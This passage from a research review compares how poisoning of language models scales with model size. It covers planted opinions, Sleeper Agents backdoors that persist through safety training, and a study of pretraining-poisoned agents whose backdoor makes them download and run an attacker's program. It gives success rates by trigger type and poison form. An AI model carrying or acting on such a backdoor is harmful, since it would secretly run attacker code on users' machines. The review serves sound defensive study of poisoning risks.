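At the lowest rate, however, the effect remaining after tuning showed no clear trend with model size. It was between 1.5 and 4.2 points at every size, and the share that survived tuning fell mainly because the larger models started with a larger effect. Differences of a point or two also mean little in a test with 20 questions per pair of companies. The evidence that tuning protects larger models is clearest at 0.1%, where all the models started with almost the same effect.

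Larger models may learn more from the clean answers, as they often do from poison in fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every size, which raises the same doubt as in the fine-tuning comparisons.

The wording of the poison mattered too. Poison written as a labelled dialogue or as questions and answers still had an effect of 2 to 3 points in the largest model after tuning. Poison without labels had almost as strong an effect before tuning but none afterwards.

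### Backdoors in larger models can persist better

Experiments on backdoors suggest the opposite. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two kinds of backdoor into models from Anthropic's Claude family, then gave the models standard safety training. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors tended to persist, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. But these backdoors came from fine-tuning, so the result does not show what happens to poison seen during pretraining, perhaps only a few times among billions of other tokens.

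In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned them into agents that carry out requests by running commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data with a backdoor that makes the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. Post-training used only clean data and had three stages: fine-tuning on examples, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

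The experiments compared two kinds of trigger. One is a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, and the other is an ordinary string, such as a certain kind of file path, that can occur in the user's own request. The experiments also compared two kinds of poison. Demonstrations are sample conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the harmful command. Declarations are ordinary documents, such as technical notes, that state that the trigger calls for that command.

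The table shows the results for declarations after all post-training. An attack on a prompt counts as successful if the agent produces the harmful command in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned documents and the poison rate were both constant. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of parameter count better than the experiment with comments. Unlike in normal practice, the smallest model had 167 tokens per parameter and the largest only 25.

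The success rates look high because a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the command. If every prompt were equally likely to trigger the command, a rate of 92.7% would correspond to about 8% per attempt, and 13.1% to about 0.4%. Prompts probably differ, which would make the average rates per attempt higher. The ranking of the model sizes for the ordinary trigger is clear, but the largest model may not produce the command in most individual attempts.

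The trend for the rare trigger is less certain. The 10.5% figure is an average of three training runs, and Hu and colleagues separately report that one of them reached 20.0%. The other two must therefore average about 6%, not far above the 4.0% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. With a rare trigger and demonstrations, the attack's success rate never exceeded 1% at any size and was 0.0% for the largest model at the end of training. This seems inconsistent with their statement that success rises with size in every configuration.

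Larger models' greater skill could also explain part of the trend. The attack succeeds only if the agent reproduces a specific command, including an address it last saw during pretraining, in a format it learned later. A larger model may do this better even if it retains the poison no better than a smaller one. The attack rarely worked until fine-tuning had taught the models the format.

### Why the two trends differ

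Instruction tuning erased more of the planted opinions in larger models, while the backdoor in command-line agents survived better in larger models. This is likely in part because the backdoor depends on a trigger that clean training examples never contain, so training on them does little to remove the response. Similarly, clean inputs in the earlier linear classifier example don't constrain the weight that responds to the trigger. An opinion planted without a trigger affects ordinary answers, which instruction tuning changes directly.

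The form of the poison also matters. In the largest agent with the ordinary trigger, declarations succeeded on 92.7% of prompts and demonstrations on only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that declarations teach the model a fact it can later act on, while demonstrations teach a way of responding that post-training easily overwrites. The poisoned comments were answers to questions, so they were closer to demonstrations. The two experiments also covered size ranges that barely overlap, with the largest model in the comment experiment at 1.3 billion parameters and the largest agent at 4 billion.

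The minimum poisoning rate for a lasting backdoor is also unclear. Hu and colleagues tested lower rates on the 4-billion-parameter agent with declarations and the rare trigger, using one training run per rate. Success after post-training fell from 20.0% at a rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%. The lowest rate still amounts to 2,500 documents, ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish in models of up to 13 billion parameters before post-training. They did not repeat these low-rate runs at the smaller sizes, so they showed that larger models retain a backdoor better only at the 0.1% rate. At that rate, an attacker would need to poison a very large number of documents in a frontier model's training data.
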